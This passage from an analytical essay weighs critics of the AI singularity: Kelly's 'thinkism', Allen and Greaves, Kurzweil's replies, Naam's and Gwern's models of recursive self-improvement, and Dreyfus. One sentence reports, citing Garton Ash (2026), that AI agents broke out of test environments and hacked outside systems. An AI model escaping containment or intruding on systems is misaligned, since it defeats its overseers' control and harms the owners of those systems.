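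None of this addresses the other half of Pinker's claim, that an intelligent system can know about the world only what observation and experiment have revealed. A model could get the top score on every test in the set and still be unable to determine whether a new drug is safe until someone had given it to patients. The Navier–Stokes result does not contradict this half of the claim, because a mathematical proof does not require experiments. Kevin Kelly devoted an essay to this limit in 2008.

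## Kevin Kelly: thinking alone does not solve problems

Kelly conceded more to believers in the singularity than most critics did. In *Thinkism*, an essay he posted on his blog, The Technium, in late 2008, he wrote that nothing in the universe or in human minds seemed to prevent people from making a machine as smart as themselves. He thought a smarter one was probably possible too, though he was less sure of that. He wrote that it might well appear by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, or long before. He bet that it would come from Google rather than from Apple, IBM or "two unknown guys in a garage", and that it would emerge from the internet's computers as a whole.

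The bet was about half right. Google is a leading AI developer in 2026, but so are OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not exist in 2008. None of their models emerged from the internet unaided, although engineers trained them largely on text people had posted online.

Kelly then imagined a smarter-than-human AI arriving on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday. He asked what would happen the next day and answered "not much".

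### The day after

He was attacking a scenario he attributed to "Singularitans". In it, a new AI absorbs all the spare computing power on the internet within hours, then manages to "crack the protein folding problem for artificial proteins in a few more hours". Solving that problem means predicting what shape a chain of amino acids will take, which largely determines what the protein does. The AI emails orders to a dozen laboratories that make such chains and receives the results by courier two days later. Once mixed, the proteins assemble themselves into a tiny device, controlled by sound, that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

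Kelly thought this confused intelligence with work. He quoted a claim from an article by the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the future of AI, that even humans could probably solve the difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think. He called this belief "thinkism", the idea that anyone can solve a problem by thinking about it smartly enough.

Kelly argues that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading all the existing papers and thinking about them, because the papers don't contain enough of the right facts. Researchers have to do experiments to get those facts. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace however fast the experimenter thinks. A computer model of a cell could run faster, but researchers would still have to test it against real cells, and those tests would be slow too.

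Kelly expected AI to speed up science and to ask questions that no human would ask. He denied only that great discoveries would follow within a day or even a year. Kurzweil was taking 250 pills a day in the hope of living until 2045, when new technology might keep him alive indefinitely. Kelly mentioned the pills, but he did not rest his case on the easier argument that the date was wishful thinking. He was right not to, since a forecast can be correct even if the forecaster wants it to be true.

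Kelly overstated one example. He wrote that even physicists a thousand times smarter would "know nothing new" about subatomic particles without a collider. In 1964 Peter Higgs and other theorists predicted a new particle by thinking about existing results, which gave them a good idea of what to look for. But it took until 2012, when physicists at the Large Hadron Collider found the particle, to learn whether they were right. That 48-year wait fits Kelly's main point better than his opponents'.

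The protein-folding step has since been tested. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how DeepMind's AlphaFold learns from large databases to predict a protein's folded structure from its amino acid sequence. Biologists had spent about fifty years filling those databases, and the 2020 version learned from some 170,000 structures that they had determined by experiment. The scenario's author was right that a computer could work out a fold quickly, and Kelly was right that thought alone would not have been enough. But once the old experiments were on file, AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many other proteins without a new experiment for each, a possibility Kelly's essay leaves out.

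### How much faster?

Kelly put no number on his claim, beyond saying that thinking was "maybe even a small part" of science. A simple formula makes it exact. Suppose that thinking takes a share f of the time a project needs, and that experiments and other physical work take the rest. If AI makes the thinking k times faster and changes nothing else, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

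As k grows, f/k shrinks towards zero but 1 − f stays the same, so the speed-up can never exceed 1 / (1 − f). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that adding processors to a computer does not speed up the part of a program that has to run in sequence.

The speedup depends heavily on f, as two hypothetical ten-year projects show. In the first, thinking takes 30 per cent of the time (f = 0.3). Infinitely fast thought would make the project about 1.4 times faster, so it would still take seven years. In the second, thinking takes 80 per cent of the time (f = 0.8), and infinitely fast thought would make the project five times faster, cutting it to two years. Thinking only ten times faster would achieve most of these gains, making the first project nearly 1.4 times faster and the second about 3.6 times faster.

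These shares are only illustrations, and nobody has a single figure for science as a whole. Thinking takes up nearly all the time in pure mathematics and much less of it in a long drug trial. If it takes less than half the time in most research, as Kelly suspected, even an infinitely fast thinker would speed up that research by less than a factor of two.

The calculation assumes, however, that a better thinker would run the same experiments at the same speed as before. Kelly's critics disputed exactly that.

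### Fewer, better and parallel experiments

A long reply, *Think Twice* (2013), proposed that a superintelligence could run experiments faster, get more out of each one, run many side by side and choose the most useful ones to begin with. It might need ten experiments, the reply suggested, where a lesser mind would need a thousand. If better thinking divides the time for experiments by m, the speed-up becomes

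1 / ((1 − f)/m + f/k)

In the first invented project, infinitely fast thought and m = 10 give a speed-up of about 14 times instead of 1.4. The dispute between Kelly and his critics is therefore much more about m than about k, because a mind's raw speed matters less than whether it can find a way to shorten the laboratory work.

*Think Twice* uses historical examples to suggest that thinking alone could solve problems. Ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first known flight of one was in 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses about 2,700 years ago, but nobody used them to see a cell until the seventeenth century. In such cases people had everything they needed except the idea. These are good examples of slow thinking, but they were chosen in hindsight. An ancient inventor would have had to pick the balloon out of many other plausible ideas that do not work, and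 the usual way to do that is to try them.

The reply also cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon from a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits, and concludes that clever minds can get a long way on very little data. But the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like. The 42 pixels were enough to pick a familiar face out of memory, and would have taught someone who had never seen him almost nothing about him. The study shows that existing knowledge can replace new data, as it did for AlphaFold. That is some help to a machine that has read very widely, but less so in fields where nobody has yet collected the knowledge.

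Running experiments in parallel is already common. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 nanolitres of each, and imagines warehouses full of such machines. This saves a lot of time when the experiments are independent. When each depends on the result of the last, a rich laboratory can still save time by running every version of the second experiment it might need before the first is finished. Similarly, the Manhattan Project built several kinds of plant for making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. But a project cannot finish sooner than its longest indispensable experiment. A thousand simultaneous one-year trials of a heart drug would not show what the drug does over twenty years. Researchers can sometimes use an early sign, such as a substance in the blood, to predict the later outcome, but somebody first has to wait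 long enough to confirm that the sign predicts it.

Some of the replies prove less than they were meant to. *Think Twice* estimates that innovation ran three to four times faster during the Second World War than before it because of more money, more scientists and harder work, all of which an AI could supply by copying itself. The estimate is rough, as the paper notes, and radar and the jet engine were well under way before the war. Even if it is right, Kelly could accept a speedup of that size without changing his essay. The paper also suggests that a superintelligence might measure its calendar in microseconds. But a one-year experiment would still take a year, which would feel like ten million years to a mind that ran ten million times faster than a human one.

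Simulation is the more serious challenge. A reader of Kelly's *Thinkism*, which he later republished in his newsletter, pointed to the "digital twins" that biologists and astrophysicists build, and argued that once a model contains much of the real system, experimenting on the model is a way of thinking about the system. In the formula, this moves work from the slow share to the fast one. Kelly answered in a 2017 essay that a simulation can run faster than the system it models only by leaving something out, so a complete model of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body.

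Kelly was right about complete models, but useful models always leave some details out. An engineer can design a bridge without simulating its atoms, since centuries of building and testing have shown which details to ignore. Biologists do not yet know which details they can safely ignore for most of what happens in a cell, and they will need experiments to find out. Simulation should therefore help most in fields that are already well understood.

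Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took a position between the two sides in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much a little more intelligence adds when everything else stays the same, much as economists ask what an extra worker adds to a farm with a fixed amount of land. The speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and the laws of physics were among the things he said can limit what intelligence can achieve. He rejected the idea that AI would transform the world within seconds or days, for much the same reason as Kelly.

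But he found it equally implausible that greater intelligence would add very little. He expected AI to get round many of the obstacles over time, for example by inventing better experimental methods, and predicted that biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. If thinking takes 30 per cent of the time in biology, this speed-up of about ten times would require AI to cut the time for experiments to a seventh, even if the thinking took no time at all. There is now some evidence from mathematics, AI research and medicine on whether it can. The disagreement had shrunk a good deal since 2008, because Kelly had argued against a revolution in days and sixteen years later the head of a leading AI company was not predicting one.

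### "You can relax"

Kelly concluded, "Because thinkism doesn't work, you can relax." This was reasonable advice for his main audience, people who expected sudden abundance and immortality. But it does not follow that people can relax about the dangers, because a slow transformation can still be harmful.

Kelly would need a further premise to conclude that slow progress in AI would be safe. Like Pinker in 2015, he might say that people would use the extra time to correct mistakes. People often do, but having time doesn't guarantee it. Companies began selling leaded petrol for cars in 1923 despite warnings that it would poison people, and the last country stopped selling it in 2021. People might also see little to correct if an AI behaved well while it was weak, as Bostrom feared.

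Kelly might also say that doing harm takes slow experiments, just as curing cancer does. This is true of some kinds of harm, and it is a good reason to doubt the story about the couriered proteins, in which a completely new technology works on the first try. But in computer crime, an attacker can fail and try again within seconds. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, notes that AI agents developed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken out of their test environments in the previous few months and hacked into outside systems. A machine could also do a great deal of damage with weapons or methods that people have already tested.

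### Kelly's later views

By 2017 Kelly no longer simply told his readers to relax. In that year's essay he called superhuman AI "a remote possible existential threat" and supported efforts to give AI systems human values. He compared the threat to an asteroid strike, which he thought justified paying some people to watch for asteroids but should not dictate other policy. The comparison depends on the risk being very small. Astronomers can use craters and tracked orbits to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but Kelly had no comparable record for AI.

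In the same essay, Kelly extended his criticism of thinkism to the intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence alone cannot invent a better kind of mind, because doing so also takes data, experiments, and trial and error. This challenged Good more directly than anything Kelly had written in 2008, because Good's argument treats the design of machines as a purely intellectual activity. If design also requires slow experiments, each generation of machines has to wait for the results before it can build the next.

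Other parts of the essay have aged badly. Kelly argued that a general-purpose mind could not outperform specialised ones because every design involves trade-offs. He also claimed that AI was not getting twice as smart even every ten years. General-purpose language models have since overtaken specialised programs at many tasks and, as Alexander notes, have often gained new skills without special training.

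Kelly has kept his view that the singularity will always seem near. Even before "Thinkism" he had argued that an exponential curve looks the same at every point, so people anywhere on it will think they are about to take off. Kurzweil (2006) made the better argument in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, where he agreed that the growth was smooth but denied that its effects were. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 computers, only a few thousand scientists cared. The doubling from 10 million to 20 million looked identical on a logarithmic chart but changed the world far more.

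In September 2026 Kelly made the argument again, to the historian Nils Gilman. According to Gilman's *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026), Kelly said that people can recognise a singularity only in retrospect. He gave the example of language, which nobody recognised as a singularity at the time. If so, the fact that nobody can identify an AI singularity today is not evidence against one. Kelly also found it "kind of silly" that people expect AI either to make them immortal or to kill them all, with nothing in between. He expects slow, uneven improvement that creates new problems.

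Kelly now uses "thinkism" more broadly. In an interview for Substack's *Open Tab*, he applied it to the belief that people can work out in advance what a technology is good and bad for. He considers AI inevitable but thinks people can choose its character. He believes they can steer it only by using it, so a ban would give up that chance. This is sensible advice about most inventions, whose early failures are small enough to learn from. It is riskier for a technology that might fail badly before anyone has learned enough, which is what people who worry about superintelligence fear.

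Kelly also thinks present systems lack much of what makes up a mind. In a post on The Technium, he compares intelligence to a chemical compound made of dozens or perhaps hundreds of elements that nobody has yet identified. In another post, *Three Modes of Cognition*, he says language models have a kind of "super-smartness" from reading every book, and he treats a sense of the physical world and continuous learning as separate abilities.

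He regards this ignorance as a practical problem. *Without a theory of intelligence* (Kelly, 2026) compares AI developers to the builders of early steam engines, who wasted years on inefficient machines because they had no theory of heat. Kelly thinks there is a good chance that developers will need a theory of intelligence before they can give an AI reliable values. They now attempt this by "unscientific trial and error". In line with his 2008 essay, he expects them to find the theory by building and testing many kinds of artificial mind, whereas Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that the understanding would have to come first.

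## Paul Allen and Mark Greaves: the mind is too complex to copy soon

In October 2011 Paul Allen and Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a short essay in *MIT Technology Review* that disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. They allowed that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming". They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether it was near.

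Both men had some experience of the problem, which probably helps explain why they thought software would be the slow part. Allen had founded an institute for brain science in Seattle in 2003. Greaves directed research at Allen's company Vulcan, which was trying to build a program that could answer science exam questions. In an early trial, specialists translated about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into logical rules by hand, at a cost of roughly $10,000 a page.

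Allen and Greaves began with the law of accelerating returns, which they said only described past rates of progress and would hold until it stopped holding. Their main argument was that even if hardware kept improving on schedule, someone would still have to create far more capable software. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), which prints long extracts from both sides, quotes their central claim that such software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". They added that researchers were just scraping the surface of that understanding.

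### Three ways to get the software

According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves considered three ways to create the software: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought each was unlikely to succeed by 2045.

Allen and Greaves argued that brain science does not advance smoothly. Their examples were the discoveries of long-term potentiation (the lasting strengthening of connections between neurons that are active together), the arrangement of the cortex in columns, and the adult brain's ability to rewire itself. Nobody could have predicted when these discoveries would come, and they made neuroscientists revise what they thought they knew. The two also described a "complexity brake". As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated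 theories, so each further level of understanding takes more work than the last. Allen and Greaves did not think this would go on for ever, because the brain is finite.

Horgan had made a similar case in his *IEEE Spectrum* essay, *The consciousness conundrum* (2008), which reported that brain specialists found the singularity's supporters naive. He stressed that nobody knew the neural code, the rules by which electrical pulses in neurons carry perceptions, memories and decisions. He cited the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, who held that every brain is unique and keeps changing with experience, so the code might differ between people. That would be a serious obstacle to uploading a particular person, though an AI would need only one code that works. Still, one contributor to Edge's *What have you changed your mind about* (2008) was cautiously optimistic that scientists would crack the neural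 code within a few decades.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, soon objected that people could copy a brain without understanding it, because scanners let them simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had already answered this point in a passage quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. For a programmer who wants to simulate a bird's flight, "simply having a complete diagram of bird anatomy isn’t sufficient", because the programmer also has to know how the parts work together. Similarly, a brain scan shows which cells touch which, but someone still has to find out what each kind of cell does with the signals it receives.

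Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* supports Allen and Greaves's argument. Biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons in 1986, and 25 years later nobody had turned it into a simulation that behaved like the worm. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave further reasons for doubt in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He described an IBM simulation of 1.6 billion neurons that used 147,456 processors and still ran 600 times slower than a real brain. Its neurons lacked the receptors on which neurotransmitters and many drugs act, and it left out the glial cells, which surround neurons and also play some part in thought. Scanners that spared the living brain could not show anything smaller than a group of about 10,000 neurons, while those that could show single connections destroyed the tissue. Naam believed uploading was possible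 and that the missing details might not matter, but he thought nobody would know until someone tried.

The essay's pessimism about copying the mind has held up well. In 2025 a consortium that included Allen's institute published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about half a billion connections. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

That left AI built from scratch. Allen and Greaves called existing systems brittle, meaning that they failed on questions outside the narrow area their programmers had prepared for. A chess program could not use its skill in another game, and a medical program with detailed knowledge of the human body could not infer that a tightrope walker must have a good sense of balance. In the discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a reader suspected that once an AI could make that inference,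 human-like AI would not be far away. "Brittle" was a fair description of software in 2011, but language models have easily made inferences like the one about the tightrope walker since the early 2020s.

The weakest argument in Allen and Greaves's essay is that the complexity brake would slow this kind of research too. The brake describes what happens to scientists studying a natural system they did not design. Engineers who only want something that works may avoid much of that complexity. Simulating a real bird requires detailed knowledge of birds, but the Wright brothers flew in 1903 without it, and deep learning later produced capable software with little help from a theory of cognition.

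There is also a gap in the logic of the three routes. Human-level AI needs only one of them to succeed, so they can each be unlikely while success by some route is likely. If each had a 30 per cent chance by 2045, and the three were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be

1 − 0.7³ = 66%

If each route had a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 27 per cent. The routes are not fully independent, since a single obstacle could block them all, and this lowers the total. But Allen and Greaves's argument works only if each route is very unlikely to succeed, and their evidence against the third was mostly that AI had disappointed people so far.

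### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011) answered in the same magazine a week later. In *Kurzweil responds*, he complained that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near*, since the essay cited only an article from 2001. He had some grounds for this, because the book has a chapter of answers to critics, partly reprinted on the web page *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, and one of those answers deals with the complexity of the brain.

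He defended the law of accelerating returns by arguing that many scientific laws describe the combined effect of events that nobody can predict individually. Physicists cannot predict where a given gas molecule will be in a minute, but the gas as a whole follows the laws of thermodynamics very precisely. He thought unpredictable technology projects likewise added up to a predictable trend. In his view, when one method reached its limits, the pressure to find another produced a successor, as happened when vacuum tubes gave way to the transistor in the 1950s.

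The comparison is weaker than it looks. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and their individual differences average out because they move largely independently. Technology projects are far fewer, and they influence one another. Kurzweil's history of computing has five successive technologies, so the trend had continued through four changes of method, which is encouraging but a small sample. And the trend he could document was in the price and performance of computers, whereas Allen and Greaves were talking about knowledge of the mind, for which nobody had documented a trend.

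Software could improve quickly too, as Rose's factoring comparison had suggested. In December 2010 President Obama's science advisers reported that a standard production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors had sped up the solution by a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of roughly 43,000. But programmers knew exactly what a correct answer to that problem looked like, and they had no such definition of general intelligence.

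Allen and Greaves had written that evolution and the environment had individually refined every structure and circuit in the brain. Kurzweil's most interesting reply was that this was impossible, because the genome is too small to hold so much detail. The brain has about 100 trillion connections among roughly 100 billion neurons. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, or a little under five bytes, so a full list of connections would take up more than 400 trillion bytes. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which Kurzweil thought would compress to about 50 million because so much of it is repetitive. A design that short must build the brain mostly by repeating patterns, with variations.

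Kurzweil had already argued about this with the biologist PZ Myers. According to Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), they agreed that nobody could work out the brain's design from the genome alone, and that researchers would have to examine the brain itself. They disagreed about how much the size of the genome reveals.

The genome's size reveals something about the brain's complexity, but not how long the brain will take to copy. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet centuries of study did not exhaust the game. A genome also does nothing outside a cell that can already read it, so its size in bytes leaves out some of the information needed to build a brain. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* adds that the cerebellum, one of Kurzweil's examples of repetition, is a poor guide to the complexity of the cerebrum, where most of what people call thinking happens. Still, Kurzweil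 showed that evolution cannot have specified each circuit separately. Much of the remaining detail must come from experience, and he pointed out that an AI can learn from experience too.

He also denied ever proposing to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. Researchers would study how each type of neuron works and how the larger parts connect, then borrow the principles. He remarked that AI had often made progress with little insight into how the brain performs the same functions. This was his best reply, because it undercut the assumption that the science had to come first, but he gave it little emphasis. It also made his own timetable for scanning the brain less relevant.

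Kurzweil and Allen continued to disagree in much the same terms. According to Big Think, Kurzweil later attributed Allen's view to "scientist's pessimism", in which people struggling with the next generation of a technology cannot take seriously a description of the tenth. Allen, according to Innovation Toronto, drew a comparison with a medieval blacksmith faced with a jet engine. Neither remark helps to predict when the mind might be copied.

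### How far, and how fast

AI Impacts raised a simpler objection, that the essay measures neither the speed of progress nor the distance left to go. Even if researchers are scraping the surface and their progress is irregular, it doesn't follow that they will miss a particular year. AI Impacts noted that people with at least as much expertise disagreed with Allen, and concluded that the question was open.

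How soon neuroscientists could finish depends on how fast their knowledge grows. Suppose, for illustration, that in 2011 they had a thousandth of the knowledge they needed, so they would have to double it about ten times. If each doubling took three years, they would finish in 2041, in time for Kurzweil's forecast. If each took five years, they would finish in 2061. If knowledge grew by a constant amount each year instead, the work could take many centuries. In all three cases, neuroscientists in 2011 would have been only "scraping the surface." The complexity brake makes the fastest case less likely, but Allen and Greaves never estimated how strong it was. Kurzweil had plenty of numbers, but they measured computers and scanners rather than knowledge of the brain.

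Allen and Greaves both stayed in the field after the essay. Allen founded a second institute, for AI, in 2014 and died in 2018. Greaves ran AI research at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, and later became executive director of AI2050. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Wendy Schmidt fund the programme, which pays researchers to work on what has to go right for AI to benefit society by 2050.

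### Naam's arithmetic

Allen and Greaves were writing about people who study brains, but something like their brake might also slow machines that design better machines, because the easiest improvements tend to come first. The discussion *Why AI may not foom* quotes David Chalmers, who called such diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to the idea that a gain in intelligence brings an equal gain in the ability to create intelligence. Naam quantified this obstacle in two guest posts for the novelist Charles Stross's blog in early 2014.

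He started from chemistry. An exact simulation of a molecule becomes hopeless beyond a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods take time that grows with the square of the problem's size. Suppose that designing a mind is like that. Call the intelligence of the human design team 1, and let a designer of level L, working for a time T, produce a machine of level N, where

N² = L × T

A machine of level 2 that works for one unit of time can design a machine of level √2 = 1.41, about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself. This was Naam's original figure, and he concluded it was "not escape velocity".

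By the same rule, a human team of level 1 would produce only a level 1 machine in one unit of time, and would need four units to build the level 2 machine. If that machine also gets four units, its successor reaches √8 = 2.83, a gain of 41 per cent, and the one after that reaches 3.36, a further gain of 19 per cent. Naam gives these figures in the updated version of his post. The series levels off at 4, twice the level of the first machine.

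A reader, Paul Baumbart, charted what happens when the difficulty rises more or less steeply. The table applies the same rule to several powers of the intelligence level, assuming in each case that the human team can only just build a machine of level 2.

| Difficulty grows with | First machine | Second | Third | Fourth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself (power 1) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | None |
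| Power 1.1 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 | 2,048 |
| Power 1.5 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 8 |
| Square (power 2) | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4 |
| Cube (power 3) | 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Naam inferred that there would be no takeoff unless the difficulty was linear or very close to it. But the limit is extremely sensitive to the exponent, and he chose an exponent of two by analogy with chemistry. The novelist William Hertling (2014) wrote a friendly rebuttal, *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, in which he compared the whole question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations from values that nobody knows well enough to get a useful answer.

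### The assumption that carries the result

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern gave the most thorough reply, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Gwern objected that the 70 per cent figure could not be literally right, because a machine could "design" one exactly as intelligent as itself by making a copy. The larger problem was that Naam's model gives each generation the same amount of computing and time, which creates the ceiling.

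Gwern's point is easy to verify in the square-law case. Designing a machine of level 8 has a difficulty of 64, so a machine at Naam's supposed limit of 4 could do it in 16 units of time. The human team took four units to get from level 1 to level 2, and the next doubling takes eight, so progress slows a great deal but does not stop.

If the available computing doubles every time intelligence does, each doubling of intelligence takes four units and growth is steady. Growth speeds up only if computing more than doubles, so under the square law an intelligence explosion needs computing to grow faster than intelligence. Gwern thought this quite possible, since a capable AI could run many copies of itself and acquire more machines. But copies need computers to run on, and factories and power stations take years to build. Naam therefore had good reason to deny that an AI would ascend in the blink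 of an eye, but much less reason to say that it would level off.

Gwern also argued that growth could be important even if it had a limit. Naam's first machine is already twice as capable as the whole team that built it, so even at his ceiling a machine would be as capable as four such teams. In a debate recorded in Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the singularity*, Naam agreed that machines smarter than people would change the world a lot, but he objected to the word "singularity" because it suggested a graph that shoots up to infinity. Vinge had meant only that events would run away from human control, which could happen without infinite growth.

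There are other reasons why hard problems need not mean weak machines. Finding the shortest route through a long list of cities is famously difficult, but by 2007 programmers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the best possible. A small advantage can also have large effects. Ignoring draws, Gwern calculated from 2016 chess ratings that the best program would win about 94 per cent of games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. A human brain has 113 times as many neurons as a cat's. Each extra neuron may have added less than the one before, but people still took over the planet.

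Naam also argued from Intel's experience. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which help design the next ones. This loop has helped sustain Moore's law, but the doubling time has stayed roughly constant. He expected the first smarter-than-human AI to be in a similar position, less capable than all the people and computers behind it combined, and likely to receive "good job offers" from companies like Intel.

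The example is good, but it fits Gwern's account as well as Naam's. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Improvements had become much harder to find, as one would expect from the complexity brake, and the industry had kept up the pace by adding people. Better chips did not make Intel's engineers smarter or more numerous, whereas an AI that designs a better AI also produces a better designer.

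More recent work has tried to estimate the power instead of assuming it. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, and concludes that the software has probably improved faster. In Naam's terms, this would put the power below 1, if the efficiency of software is a fair substitute for intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds explosive growth harder to reach than recent economic models imply. Its result depends heavily on how long each trip around the loop takes, which Naam held constant.

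## Hubert Dreyfus: early successes do not lead to human-like intelligence

Allen and Greaves expected AI to arrive late because scientists knew too little about human thought. Hubert Dreyfus believed that AI researchers misunderstood what thought was, and he had argued this for more than forty years by the time the singularity became a popular subject. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalled teaching philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s, when students from its AI laboratory told him that philosophers had failed to understand intelligence for 2,000 years and that the laboratory was now succeeding.

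In 1963 Dreyfus accepted an invitation to evaluate the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence. Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute, Dreyfus (1965) compared these predictions with the results. The chess program that Newell and Simon had written with J. C. Shaw had lost its last official game to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late.

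### Skill without rules

Newell and Simon asked people to think aloud while they solved problems. One chess player first noticed that an enemy rook was undefended, then worked through the moves that might win it. Newell and Simon thought search explained both steps, but Dreyfus asked how the player had found the rook. People consider far fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player could hardly have checked every piece against every possible defender. Dreyfus thought the rest of the board, at the edge of the player's awareness, had made one area look promising. He called this "zeroing in", and contrasted it with "counting out" the possible moves, which was all that chess programs did.

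Dreyfus took his wider account of skill from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. On this view, people who know a city see where to turn without consulting a mental map, because their past walks have changed how the streets look to them. People's needs also help determine what matters to them, and they often discover exactly what they needed only by getting it.

Language also depends on a shared way of life. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, who might reasonably stay a mile away. Dictionary definitions don't explain the difference, but people who know what the speaker is doing rarely misunderstand.

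Dreyfus accepted that rules help beginners. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992), written with his brother Stuart, described how a chess novice follows rules about material and control of the centre, a better player sees weaknesses in a whole position, and a master simply sees the right move. An expert who goes back to the rules plays haltingly. This describes the experience of skill well, but the experience is weak evidence about what causes the skill, since a brain could follow rules that the person is unaware of. Dreyfus replied that nobody had found such rules, and that if fast unconscious search worked so well, players would have no reason to switch to slow conscious search halfway through.

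### Four assumptions

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, attributed the optimism of AI researchers to four assumptions:

- Biological: the brain processes information in separate steps, with something like on/off switches.
- Psychological: the mind works on pieces of information according to formal rules.
- Epistemological: people can put everything they know into formal, logical terms.
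- Ontological: the world consists of separate facts, each independent of the others and of any situation.

Dreyfus thought that evidence from neuroscience already counted against the biological assumption. The other three assumptions were philosophical, and he thought researchers treated them as axioms when they were hypotheses that only successful programs could support.

The list mattered because a machine need not think as people do. Dreyfus pointed out in 1965 that ions in a solution settle into equilibrium without solving equations, although a computer can calculate the result by solving them. A computer might similarly produce intelligent behaviour in a way that no brain does. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, but nobody knew the equations and the calculation would take far too long. He also accepted that an artificial agent with a body was possible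 if its parts were enough like a person's. But he denied that programmers could get the same result by giving a digital computer facts and rules.

### Which facts matter

His main reason was the problem of relevance, which he illustrated with a bet on a horse race. A program can compare the horses' ages, jockeys and past results, and Dreyfus granted that it might then do better than an average handicapper. But one horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or its jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. Either fact could decide the race, and the list of such facts is endless. A program that tries to check them all will never place its bet, while one with a fixed list will sometimes miss a fact that matters. A person who hears about the fight sees at once that it might affect the race.

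Marvin Minsky, who led MIT's AI laboratory, proposed giving programs "frames", which describe typical situations and the facts that normally matter in them. A frame for a day at the races would include the jockeys but leave out the colour of the grandstand. Dreyfus objected that the program would first have to recognise which situation it was in. If it needed a second frame to do that, it would need a third to choose the second, and so on without end.

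This was a serious objection to the programs of the time, but it proves less than Dreyfus wanted. People also overlook facts like a horse's allergy, so to match them a program only has to miss decisive facts no more often than they do. The objection also assumes that a program must check each fact separately for relevance. A neural network trained on many past races can weigh thousands of facts together without a rule for when each one matters, though it still couldn't account for a fight that nobody had recorded.

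Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, wrote a long and bad-tempered rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He made fun of a claim that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong, which robots have since done. He also accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none could exist. That objection was logically fair, but Papert's side had promised results by particular dates, and Dreyfus could show that the results were late without proving them impossible.

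### The tree and the moon

Dreyfus noticed that AI projects tended to go through the same stages: a striking early result, a large promise and then a stall. The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. His brother, who worked at RAND, made the same comparison with a monkey instead of a man.

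Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating a limited early success as the start of continuous progress toward the goal. He credited the name to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation. Bar-Hillel had seen researchers solve many translation problems quickly and conclude that only a few remained, but those few were the hard ones. His example was "The box was in the pen". A reader knows that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought no imaginable program could work this out, but language models now do it easily.

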